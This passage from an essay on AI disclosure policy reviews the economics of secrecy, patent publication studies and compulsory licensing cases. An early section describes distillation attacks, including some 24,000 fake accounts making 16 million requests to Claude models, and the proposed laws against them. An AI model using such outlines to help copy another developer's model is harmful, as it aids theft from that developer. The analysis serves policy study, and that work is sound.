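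For a short-lived model with d = 1, a month's delay costs about 9% of the model's value. On commercial grounds alone, the delay would be worth it for that one model only if it cut the leak rate from 0.2 to below about 0.09. But better defences also protect later models, and a company may want to prevent theft for safety reasons, so Anthropic's decision could be sensible even if the delay reduced the commercial value of that one model.

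Secrets can also leak when employees leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Former employees may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but it is hard to stop them from using what they remember about which experiments failed. Researchers also often want to publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (2013) treats disclosure as something firms and their scientists bargain over, and finds that patents can make it easier for them to agree on publication. A company with few patents has less reason to let its staff publish.

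Distillation is the hardest leak to avoid, because a hosted model has to answer its customers. According to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had made 16 million requests to its Claude models. That is about 670 requests per account, perhaps no more than a busy programmer would make. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion in the hypothetical training run described earlier. The copier needs a decent model of its own to start from, and gets only some of the original's abilities.

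Blocking fake accounts may not be enough to stop copiers. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that they can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to prevent.

Existing law does not fit distillation very well. Information that is readily ascertainable cannot be a trade secret, and American law generally lets people reverse engineer a product they obtained honestly. A developer can argue that access through 24,000 fake accounts was not honest. But it would still have to show that its outputs produced the rival's abilities, which Huxiu considers difficult, and the people responsible may be beyond the reach of American courts.

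The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, now before Congress, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that distil American models. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed such a bill, but it had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. Any law would also have to leave room for ordinary distillation, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

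### Exclusivity the state did not grant

The state can get inventors to disclose because it can refuse them a patent if they don't. It didn't grant AI developers their exclusivity, so it can't threaten to withhold it, and a developer that refuses to disclose keeps everything it already has. This is probably the biggest problem with using the patent bargain as a model for AI.

Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year. With d = 1 and L = 0.2, keeping it secret is worth about $7.7 billion to the developer. If releasing the model ended that income, the government would have to offer something worth at least $7.7 billion or compel the release.

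The state does support the exclusivity that AI developers get from secrecy. Trade secret protection is a state grant too. Congress made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in 1996, and in 2016 it let owners sue in federal court. Courts enforce the nondisclosure agreements that employees sign and the terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models. Some developers also benefit from public research money, government contracts, and export controls that keep advanced chips from foreign competitors. In principle, a government could reserve all of these protections and benefits for developers who disclose.

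I think the reply is correct, but the leverage it gives is limited.

Withdrawing legal protection would make secrets leak faster, but the developer would still have its passwords, guards and chips. If the leak rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5, secrecy would lose half its value for a product that never becomes obsolete, but only 19% for one that lasts about a year. The government would also make it easier to steal models that it may consider dangerous.

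Making trade secret protection conditional would also be difficult in practice. A patent examiner can ask an applicant for more information, but nobody applies for a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that no one can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and most companies simply assert that it does. A government would need some way of inspecting the secrets first, presumably in confidence.

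New protection against distillation would be easier to bargain over, because developers don't have it yet. Congress could grant it only to developers that disclose certain things about their models. A developer could refuse and keep its secrets, so it would accept only if the protection were worth more to it than the secrecy it gave up.

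## Does publishing inventions lead to more invention?

Disclosure can lead to further inventions only if people read patents and learn something new from them. Legal scholars have argued for at least twenty years about whether people do.

### Do engineers read patents?

Roin (2005) argues in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)* that patent disclosures "play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", meaning that firms learn little from each other's patents. Devlin (2010) gives several reasons for this view in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*. Many patents are too vague to teach much, and he considers those in information technology perhaps the worst. Engineers also have little incentive to read patents. There are so many that searching them is expensive, and American courts can triple the damages against a company that knowingly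 infringes a patent, so a company may be safer if its staff have never read the patent. The product itself also often reveals the invention without the patent.

A patent may meet every legal requirement and still explain little of the science behind the invention. Seymore (2019) points out in *Patenting the Unexplained* that inventors need not know how or why their inventions work.

Fromer (2009), in *Patent Disclosure*, agrees that patents explain inventions badly but thinks this is a reason to improve them. She doubts that people can learn as much from products as the sceptics suppose. She cites estimates that owners neither use nor license between 40% and 90% of patents, so those inventions may have no product to take apart. When there is a product, the seller can sometimes forbid reverse engineering as a condition of sale. She would separate the technical part of a patent from the legal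 part, stop penalising people for reading patents, and put patents into the databases that researchers already search, as is done in chemistry.

There was little evidence on who reads patents. In a 1994 survey of research managers at manufacturing firms, about half of the American respondents said patents had been a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project, compared with 62% for scientific publications. In Japan, patents were the most important source. Critics often cited the survey as evidence that scientists learn little from patents, but these results don't support that claim.

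Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012). She reported in IPWatchdog (2013) that 64% had read patents, and that 60% of those looking for scientific information had found something useful. One respondent said that patents can "help you from going down a road that has already been traveled". Another trusted patents more than academic papers, saying that academics deliberately leave out steps.

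But only 38% of the patent readers thought they could reproduce what they had read about, despite the enablement requirement. Some may have been reading outside their speciality. Ouellette and some former colleagues also examined individual nanotechnology patents and found that they contained useful information not in the scientific literature but left out many details.

Only three of the 211 researchers surveyed seemed to be avoiding reading patents for fear of higher damages. A commenter on her article reasonably questioned whether people who avoid patents for legal reasons would admit it to a researcher. Her later survey, *Who reads patents?* (2017), covered more fields and again found that few researchers were deterred. Those in biotechnology and chemistry used patents the most.

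Neither Ouellette nor Devlin thinks that disclosure justifies the cost of the patent system. Both defend it mainly as a reward for inventing and commercialising things. Ouellette writes that "we require disclosure because we grant patents", and thinks governments could demand better disclosure without discouraging many inventors. Devlin worries more about discouraging them, and would rather have a system with no disclosure at all than one that demanded so much disclosure that fewer people invented.

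### Publishing the same patents sooner

To measure the effect of publication, economists need a case in which access to patent documents changed while the exclusive right stayed the same. The 1999 Act that introduced publication at 18 months comes close, because inventors disclosed sooner while the patent they could get stayed much the same. Before the Act took effect, the U.S. Patent Office published an application only when it granted the patent, so failed applications were never published. The new rule applied to applications filed from 29 November 2000.

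The separation isn't perfect. The Act also let patent owners claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, if the published and granted claims were substantially identical. Applicants could opt out of early publication if they gave up patenting abroad, though fewer than one in ten opted out.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. For a comparison group they used Europe, where the patent office had been publishing at 18 months since the 1970s. They took American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 and matched each to the European application for the same invention, which they call its twin. There were 316,563 American patents in the sample, according to their 2022 working paper, and the calculation was essentially this:

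effect of the Act = change in citations to the American patents − change in citations to their European twins

A citation here is a later patent's reference to an earlier one. The subtraction removes anything that affects both twins equally, such as the quality of the invention or a boom in its industry.

After the Act, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years than expected from the comparison with their twins. This is roughly two more per patent, since the average in the sample was about 14. The time before a patent received its first few citations fell by 25% to 29%, but part of that drop is automatic, because inventors can cite a document sooner if it is published sooner.

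The method depends on American inventors not routinely reading the European version. Since anybody could already read it, the method probably understates the benefit of publication. A second comparison, with Japanese twins, offers some support for this. When Hegde and colleagues measured both in the same way, the wait for a first citation fell by 37% relative to the Japanese twins but by only 20% relative to the European ones, presumably because few American engineers were reading applications in Japanese. Companies did not systematically cite their own earlier patents more, which makes sense, since they already knew about those inventions.

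The Act's supporters in Congress had argued that secrecy led to duplicated research. To test this, Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent overlapped with others in the same broad field filed 19 to 36 months later. They represented each patent as a list of the shares of its classification codes that fell into each of 7,154 technical groups, then compared the lists:

similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

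The similarity is 1 if two patents have the same mix of codes and 0 if they share none. If one patent were half footwear and half foam moulding, and another entirely footwear, their similarity would be 0.5 / (0.71 × 1), or about 0.7.

After the Act, similarity fell by about 2% among the closest pairs but rose by 12% among pairs in the middle of the range. This suggests that inventors who could see others' applications avoided repeating them but borrowed more from related work. Applicants also abandoned up to 5% fewer applications than before, though that estimate comes from a simpler before-and-after comparison without the twins.

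The evidence on duplication is weaker than the evidence on citations. The 2% fall in duplication is small, and it did not appear when the study compared the wording of patents instead of their classification codes. The study attributes this to the difficulty of reducing long documents to numbers. That may be right, but duplicated inventions ought to have similar descriptions.

### What a citation counts

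Citations are a convenient measure of learning because there are millions of them, but an imperfect one. Inventors may learn from a patent without citing it, especially if they use the idea in a product or keep their own improvement secret. They may also cite patents they learned nothing from, and patent examiners add many citations to show that part of an invention is not new.

Before the Act, American patent applications stayed secret for an average of about 31 months, and the average patent received its first citation from an application filed 30 to 33 months after its own. If every citing inventor had waited to read the patent before filing, the first citation should have come noticeably later. Some must have filed while the patent was still secret, and unless they had seen a foreign version, somebody probably added the reference afterwards.

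Citation counts also depend on timing, because patents filed later have had less time to collect citations. Hegde and colleagues found that citations to the European twins had not fallen, as they would have if citations had simply moved to the American versions once both were public. Over three years, however, American patents received slightly fewer citations after the Act, perhaps because the count now started at publication instead of at the grant, when a patent gets more attention.

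Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, studied the same Act differently, comparing 160,232 families of American patents filed in the year before or after the rule took effect. They looked for a jump in citations at the date itself. Inventions filed a few weeks apart should be much alike, so a jump is unlikely to have another cause. Publishing a year earlier increased citations by 19% when they counted from the date of publication. The increase was 11% on their strictest count, which included only citing applications filed after the grant, since those could also have appeared under the old rule.

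Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that citations rose even for inventions that a foreign patent office had already published at 18 months, and that the increase came from American patents, not foreign ones. American inventors may have been learning about these inventions for the first time, as Hegde and colleagues would argue. But American examiners and lawyers may also have known about them already and preferred to cite an American document once there was one. The main results held when Baruffaldi and Simeth counted only the citations that applicants had supplied, so examiners' habits can't be the whole explanation.

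### Patents in the public library

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) counts new patents instead of relying on citations. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full collection of American patents had to go to the Patent Office near Washington or to a patent library. There were only 20 of these libraries in 1975. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, which took until 1997.

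A new patent library was usually an existing library that had agreed to find shelf space for 20 years of patents, train its staff and let the public in free. Opening one gave people nearby easier access to patents without changing anyone's exclusive rights, which were the same across the country. The study compares 45 of the new patent libraries with 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents but no patent collection.

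In the five years after a patent library opened, people living within 15 miles obtained about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than expected from the comparison group, an increase of 18%. With other comparison groups, the estimates ranged from 8% to 20%. Beyond 15 miles, the effect was smaller and statistically insignificant. The new patents received about as many citations each as the old ones, so they don't seem to have been trivial.

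Libraries don't seem to have applied because local industry was about to grow quickly, which could otherwise have explained the increase. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said that one attraction was the annual training trip to Washington. When Furman and colleagues compared places with new libraries only with places that got theirs later, the increase was still about 13%.

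More than half of the increase in patents came from those containing a word that was new to the area but had already appeared in patents elsewhere, as one would expect if local inventors were reading other people's patents. Patents with words new to the whole country did not increase. The libraries seem to have spread existing ideas to more places, but there is no sign that they increased the number of radically new ones.

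The effect was largest in chemistry, where a patent often gives the exact structure of a molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors in chemistry estimated that reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours, compared with 3 hours for those in electrical engineering.

The antibiotic Zithromax shows how a published patent can lead to a new product. Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds since 1974 and was close to giving up when its chemists, searching at the Patent Office, found a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav company, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer patented a slightly modified version six months after Pliva's patent was published, and later agreed a licence with Pliva. Zithromax sales peaked at $2 billion a year. Disclosure ended Pfizer's long and expensive search, and Pliva was still paid because it kept its patent rights after disclosing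 the molecule.

Patent libraries were also cheap. In a small survey from the early 1990s, the average library reported about $14,000 in expenses and $43,000 in salaries connected with the service. But Furman and colleagues note that comparing inventors near the new libraries with those near other libraries wouldn't reveal a harm that affected both groups equally. For example, better access to patents might have made inventing less profitable across the country.

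### Who can use what they read

Baruffaldi and Simeth found little sign that publication helps outsiders most, even though it makes a document available to everybody. Inventors abroad and in the United States increased their citations by similar amounts, but the gains varied a good deal in other ways.

| Citations, on the strictest count | Increase from publishing a year earlier |
|---|---|
| To patents in discrete technologies, such as chemicals, where one patent may describe most of a product | 15% |
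| To patents in complex technologies, where a product draws on many patents | 9.3% |
| From patents with the greatest technical overlap | 9.0% |
| From patents with the least technical overlap | No significant change |
| From patents handled by outside patent law firms | 12.1% |
| From patents handled by companies' own lawyers, or where the data did not show who handled them | 5.7% |

Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the ability to understand and use outside knowledge. People working on nearly the same technology have more of it, and specialist law firms are better at finding the right document. Baruffaldi and Simeth conclude that early disclosure mostly helped organisations that were already well placed to use it.

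This need not contradict the finding that moderately related patents became more similar. Hegde and colleagues made those comparisons within a single broad field, so even their "distant" inventors were working on fairly closely related technologies.

Publication can also help companies license inventions. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, studied licensing in the biomedical industry, where small companies often sell the rights to their discoveries to larger ones that can develop them. After the Act, companies agreed licences about 10 months sooner on average, often shortly after publication at 18 months. Buyers could find inventions more easily and check the seller's account of them against an official document.

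### Did small firms pay for it?

While Congress was debating the Act, about 25 Nobel laureates signed a letter opposing it. They argued that early publication would hurt small inventors and benefit large multinational companies, which could study a small rival's application and move faster.

Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, found some evidence that requiring disclosure can reduce R&D. She compared firms whose inventions had typically stayed secret for more than 18 months with firms whose inventions had not, over the five years before and after the Act. The affected firms cut their R&D spending relative to firm size by 10% to 13%. The largest quarter of firms made no significant change, so the cuts came from smaller firms, which also lost market share while the largest gained it.

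Hegde and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about R&D. Publicly listed companies in fields where delays had been about 1.4 years longer before the Act increased their R&D spending by about 4% more afterwards. The researchers calculate that the government would have had to raise the R&D tax credit by at least six percentage points to produce the same increase.

The Act came into force as the dot-com bubble was collapsing, which could have distorted either result. To try to rule this out, Hegde and colleagues repeated their citation analysis without software patents. Valentine removed high-tech firms and, in another test, compared American firms with European ones, and she still found a decline.

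The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured exposure to the Act differently. Valentine sorted firms by how long their own inventions had stayed secret, which roughly measures how much each firm had to reveal. Hegde and colleagues used the average delay in the technologies where a firm was active, which also reflects how much it could learn from its rivals. They argue that their measure is better because a firm's own delays may depend on its size or its lawyers. They also report that a later paper by Valentine and Jinhwan Kim (2021) found positive effects on R&D. That paper compared the delays of a firm's competitors with the firm's own.

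A plausible interpretation is that early publication helps firms that learn more from it than they reveal, and hurts firms that reveal more than they learn. This would also explain why the library results are so favourable, since an inventor in Honolulu could read everyone else's patents without revealing anything extra. If so, total R&D could rise even while some small firms cut theirs. But these studies of R&D spending provide little evidence about start-ups too small or too new to have a record of patents and accounts.

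### Applying this to AI

Duplicated work is likely to be a larger problem in AI than in most industries, because several developers are working on similar models and keeping their training methods from one another. Hegde and colleagues found that the Act increased R&D most in industries where technology changes quickly and in those where applicants most often chose secrecy, and AI fits both descriptions well.

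However, the inventors in these studies disclosed with a patent pending, whereas an AI developer that had to publish a trade secret would lose its exclusivity. The studies can't show how developers would respond to such a requirement. Research on inventions that the government ordered kept secret also suggests that disclosure helps later inventors, but it doesn't show how AI developers would respond either.

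The delay before publication would also need to be different. In the earlier calculation for a product that lasts about a year, the developer has collected about 81% of its expected value after 18 months, if the method stays secret. The developer would lose relatively little by publishing then, but rivals might already have replaced the method. A much shorter delay would prevent more duplication, but the developer would want more in return.

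Readers would also need the resources to use what they read. Pfizer could act on Pliva's patent within six months because it already had chemists and laboratories. A training recipe for a frontier model would mostly help the few organisations with enough chips to follow it, much as early patent publication mainly helped inventors in closely related fields.

It isn't clear how much detail a training recipe would need before outsiders could follow it. Ouellette suggested in IPWatchdog that researchers could test this for software by giving programmers made-up patents with different amounts of disclosure, then measuring how long they took to write a working program and how well it ran. A government could run the same test with training recipes for small models, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

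## What happens when owners are forced to license?

Reading a patent gives nobody the right to use the invention while the patent lasts. A compulsory licence does, even if the owner refuses.

### Routes to a compulsory licence

TRIPS, a treaty binding members of the World Trade Organization, sets minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property. Article 31 lets a government grant compulsory licences, generally after the would-be user has tried and failed to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms. The government can skip that step in a national emergency, or if the use is public and non-commercial. The licence can't be exclusive, the owner must receive adequate payment, and the licensee has to produce mainly for the home market. For semiconductor technology, governments can grant licences only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive behaviour.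 For other technologies, they can choose their own grounds, as members confirmed at Doha in 2001. Brazil and Thailand have used compulsory licences to supply HIV drugs, as Moser and Voena (2009) note in *Compulsory Licensing*.

Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the American government can use a patented invention for its own purposes, or authorise a contractor to do so, without negotiating first or declaring an emergency. The owner can sue the government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use. The section also covers copyright, but not trade secrets, so the government could use it to let a contractor practise an AI developer's patented training method, but not to obtain the developer's weights.

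Courts can also order licensing when a company has abused a monopoly. More often the company agrees to it in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The telephone company AT&T and the computer maker IBM both accepted such decrees in 1956. Congress has written separate licensing rules for a few fields, such as atomic energy.

The newest route is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. The European Commission can now grant a single licence for the whole EU if it has met four conditions:

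- the EU has declared a crisis of a listed kind, such as a public health emergency
- suppliers need the invention to provide products that are indispensable in the crisis
- nothing else, including a voluntary agreement, would secure those products in time
- the owner has had a chance to comment

The licence goes only to companies that can put the invention to use quickly, and it ends with the crisis. Licensees may not export what they make. When it sets the owner's payment, the Commission considers the licensee's expected revenue, any public money that went into the invention, and how much of the development cost the owner has already recovered.

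Under Article 2, the regulation "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets". Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called the final text a win for drug companies like Pfizer and Moderna. But owners must avoid any act or omission that could undermine the licensing process. Some patents are difficult or impossible to use without know-how, so ECTA (2025), a European association of intellectual property lawyers, asks whether a licensee could rely on that duty to obtain it. This seems unlikely given Article 2.

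### Seizing enemy patents

Before the First World War, German companies dominated organic chemistry. They received 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, and a week before the armistice it extended the Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed these patents to American firms at below-market rates. The licences were non-exclusive, so several firms could use the same patent.

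Moser and Voena used this episode to measure how compulsory licensing affects invention in the country that imposes it. They divided American chemical patents into 8,422 narrow technical categories. In 335 of these, American firms had taken a licence on at least one enemy patent. If licensing helped, American inventors should have increased their patenting more in those categories than in the rest. The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as tariffs or better scientific training.

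After 1918, American inventors obtained 0.118 more patents a year than expected in each category with licensing. The average category produced 0.684 a year:

0.118 / 0.684 ≈ 17%

Other versions of the calculation gave increases of up to about 30%. The later journal version of *Compulsory Licensing*, which covers nearly 130,000 inventions, puts the increase at 20%.

The benefits came slowly. The increase first became statistically significant in 1927 and reached its full size in about 1932. The Patent Office typically took three years to grant a patent, so the main increase in applications came eight or nine years after most firms had got their licences.

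Moser and Voena tested whether American inventors might have done better even without the licences, because their German competitors were absent. They looked at French inventors, who were also behind the Germans in organic chemistry but could not get licences under the American law. French patenting did not increase in the licensed categories.

A harder problem is selection, because American firms chose which patents to license. The study would overstate the benefit of licensing if they chose fields that were about to grow anyway, and understate it if they chose fields where they were weak. They seem to have chosen weak fields. Before the war, Americans had produced 85% of the inventions in categories where enemy patents were available, but only 50% in those where firms went on to take licences.

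Moser and Voena tried to remove this bias by using the number of enemy patents available in each category, because the government had confiscated them all regardless of who wanted them. The estimated effect of one licence rose from 0.062 extra patents a year to 0.332, which suggests that the simpler estimate was too low. But the method assumes that fields with many German patents had no other reason to grow faster after the war, which is hard to establish.

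### What the German owners did

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examines 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 and finds that German inventors patented more in fields where American firms had licensed German-owned patents. After 1918, they applied for 2.97 more patents a year in these fields than expected, an increase of 28% on their earlier average of 10.77. Drug companies argue the opposite, that compulsory licensing discourages the firms whose patents are licensed from inventing.

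The 50 German firms whose patents Americans had licensed increased their patenting in those fields by 91% compared with other German firms. This estimate is rather fragile, since it falls to 35% without the years after 1924, when the largest chemical companies merged into IG Farben and divided the work among themselves.

More patents need not mean more invention, since a company that has lost some patents may file weak ones to protect what is left. Baten and colleagues checked for this by looking at which patents owners paid to renew. The renewal fee rose by 50 marks each year and reached 700 marks in the fifteenth year, so an owner would presumably not keep paying for a worthless patent. Patents renewed for at least five years increased by 17%, so weak filings probably explain some of the 28% increase, but not most of it.

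Baten and colleagues think competition explains the increase. Patenting rose most in fields that had previously had little competition, where the threat of American rivals may have pushed comfortable companies to improve. But in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German inventors' applications fell from about 29 to 24 a year. Demand for dyes had collapsed after the war.

The United States took the German firms' American patents, but the firms kept their German patents, laboratories and chemists, and they soon returned to the American market. The study therefore shows how companies responded to losing exclusivity in one foreign country, whereas an AI developer that had to release its weights would lose exclusivity everywhere at once.

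### Bell's 7,820 patents

In the 1950s, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. They bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which used technology from the company's research arm, Bell Labs. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The 1956 consent decree left it intact but required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

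The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of US patents in force. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on future patents. According to Gilbert (2019), companies that licensed these future patents had to offer Bell their own relevant patents on similar terms.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field with the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The paper estimates that without the decree, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. Each received about 0.02 more a year, an increase of 17%, or roughly 1,000 extra citations across all the patents.

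Most of the increase came from individual inventors and from young companies with few patents. Their citations to Bell's patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell preferred to trade its licences for licences to other companies' patents, so a new company had little to offer. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had such agreements, and the decree excluded them from the free licences. Their citations didn't rise, which makes it less likely that Bell's technology was becoming more useful to everyone.

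The decree did almost nothing for telecommunications, the industry it was meant to open. Nearly all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to it. Competitors could now use Bell's designs to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that the right to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise find a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

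The evidence for that lasting increase is less convincing than the evidence on citations. Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies' patenting grew by about 25% more in technical categories containing a Bell patent than in similar categories without one. But the growth began in 1953, before Bell had proposed compulsory licensing to the government, so the decree can't have caused all of it.

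Bell built on its own patents slightly less after the decree, but not enough to offset the gains elsewhere. Its research spending remained a stable share of revenue. This is only weak evidence that compulsory licensing leaves the incentive to do research intact, because Bell was a monopoly, regulators set its profits as a return on its investment, and it knew it could charge for whatever it invented next.

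### When owners see it coming

The German and American companies in these studies had made their inventions before they knew that others could license them. More than 82% of the Bell patents covered by the decree dated from before the government sued. The studies can therefore show what others do with an invention once they may use it, but not whether a company would have invested in it knowing it would have to share it. A standing rule would also affect that decision.

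The Bell case gives a small sign of how owners might react. The free licences covered only patents issued before the decree. From early 1955, when Bell seems to have known roughly what was coming, its pending applications began to take longer than other companies' to become patents. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was deliberately delaying them past the cut-off so that it could charge royalties.

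A company that expected compulsory licensing could also stop applying for patents. To illustrate this, we can add more invented numbers to the earlier comparison of patents and secrecy. Suppose a patent normally preserves 90% of the profit, but there is a 30% chance that the government will license it to everyone from the start, in which case royalties would replace only a fifth of that preserved profit.

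expected share preserved = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

In that comparison, an invention that never becomes obsolete was worth patenting if the patent preserved more than 39% of the profit, so its owner would still patent it. For an invention that lasts about a year, the threshold was 85%, so its owner would switch to secrecy. A licensing rule limited to patents could therefore lead AI developers to publish even less than they do now.

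Real companies may react less strongly. Moser and Voena cite surveys and case studies, including work by Scherer in 1977 and Chien in 2003, which suggest that companies don't respond drastically to compulsory licences. Merck did call Brazil's licence on one of its HIV drugs an "expropriation of intellectual property" and warned that it could hurt patients in the long run. How companies respond probably depends largely on how often governments grant such licences. The new European rule applies only in a declared crisis, so it should have little effect on most research budgets. If a rule applied to every frontier model, every developer would have to consider it when deciding what to invest.

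### Permission without instructions

After the war, the American company Winthrop Chemical acquired Bayer's patents and production machinery but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. The patents, which an account quoted by Moser and Voena calls "marvels of obfuscation", were little help.

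Other companies had similar trouble. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, detailed the temperatures and pressures but not the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent. DuPont's early batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green.

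These companies had permission to use the inventions but lacked know-how, the practical knowledge that people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down in full. This is probably one reason the benefits of the enemy patents took most of a decade to appear. Moser and Voena also found that DuPont's own licences increased its later patenting about four times as much as other firms' licences did. DuPont seems to have learned mainly by making the products itself.

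Bell did much more to help when it licensed the transistor, the device that replaced vacuum tubes for switching and amplifying electric current. It began offering licences on standard terms in 1952, four years before the consent decree. Companies paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell did this voluntarily, although it was still fighting the antitrust case and did not want high prices to draw attention to its market power. Its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements.

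Bell taught its licensees as well. In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to make them. Bell also published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, learned about transistors at the symposium. Sony, then a small and struggling company, took a licence soon afterwards and was selling a pocket radio by 1957.

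The transistor is the closest of these cases to AI because it is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that keeps improving as they use it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compares 72 of Bell's transistor-related patents with similar patents from other companies. After 1952, other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by about 135%. This increase was far larger, and spread over more fields, than the one the 1956 decree produced for the rest of Bell's patents. Citations didn't rise any further when the decree abolished the royalties, so the price of a licence seems to have mattered less than being able to get one.

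They then used Bell's attendance lists from the 1952 symposium and one in 1951 to see how much the teaching had contributed. The groups in this table overlap.

| Companies citing the transistor patents | Increase relative to the control group's average | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| All companies other than Bell | 136% | 100% |
| Sent staff to a symposium | 612% | 33% |
| Did not send staff | 99% | 67% |
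| Neither sent staff nor held one of the first licences | 112% | 60% |

Companies that attended increased their citations far more, but they were few, so most of the total increase came from companies that had not attended. Nagler and colleagues conclude that both the licences and the teaching mattered. They can't fully separate the two effects, because the companies that sent engineers were presumably already the most interested in transistors. Companies that stayed away could still learn from the cookbook or hire someone who knew the technology, so the 67% doesn't measure what companies can do with patents alone.

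It is also hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor. As a check, Nagler and colleagues compared citations from different fields to the same transistor patents. Citations rose strongly outside telecommunications but not within it, where Bell still controlled the market. Nagler and colleagues could not tell whether licensing led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only made them happen sooner.

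The 1956 decree required Bell to give American companies technical information as well as free patents, but foreign companies got only the patents. Watzinger and colleagues report a smaller effect for foreign companies. This is another hint that teaching matters, although foreign companies may have differed from American ones in other ways.

Vaccine production is a more recent example of the same problem. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its patents on COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic. This was more generous than a compulsory patent licence, since nobody had to apply or pay. But Moderna didn't offer to teach other companies its manufacturing process, which involves enclosing fragile genetic material in tiny droplets of fat. In early 2022, the South African company Afrigen, working with the World Health Organization, announced that it had copied the vaccine without Moderna's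 help, though it had made only laboratory quantities.

AstraZeneca gave the Serum Institute of India a licence and help with manufacturing, and the institute made more than a billion doses. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AstraZeneca's vaccine was a different kind and the institute was already the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses. But even an experienced manufacturer needed the process as well as permission to use it. A company licensed under the new European regulation could not count on getting the process. It might not be able to rely on the owner's clinical trial data to get its version approved either, since the European Union leaves that question to its separate laws on medicines.

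How much know-how an AI licensee needs depends on what it wants to do. Running a finished model takes much less teaching than starting a vaccine factory. To build a better model, the licensee would need the training recipe and the experience behind it, such as how the developer kept a large training run from going wrong. A licence to the developer's patents would provide neither the weights nor this knowledge.

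A government could order a developer to hand over its weights and check that they work, but it would find it harder to make the developer teach its rivals. Engineers can answer every question a rival asks and still not mention a problem that will delay the rival by three months. Bell taught people about the transistor fairly willingly, because it wanted to placate the government and expected to benefit from the improvements those people made. An AI developer ordered to teach its closest competitors would have much less reason to do it well.

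## How does patent law keep a dangerous invention secret?

Winthrop Chemical had Bayer's machines but couldn't run them because nobody had written down how. A good patent specification supplies such instructions, which the government wants to keep secret for some inventions. During the Second World War, the U.S. Navy had a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with practically no loss of speed. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and they would not be able to copy it in any reasonable time. But he thought a patent application for it would deserve a secrecy order, because an application "is a book which tells the complete story". The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) recounts his testimony in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a long and mostly critical inquiry into secrecy orders.

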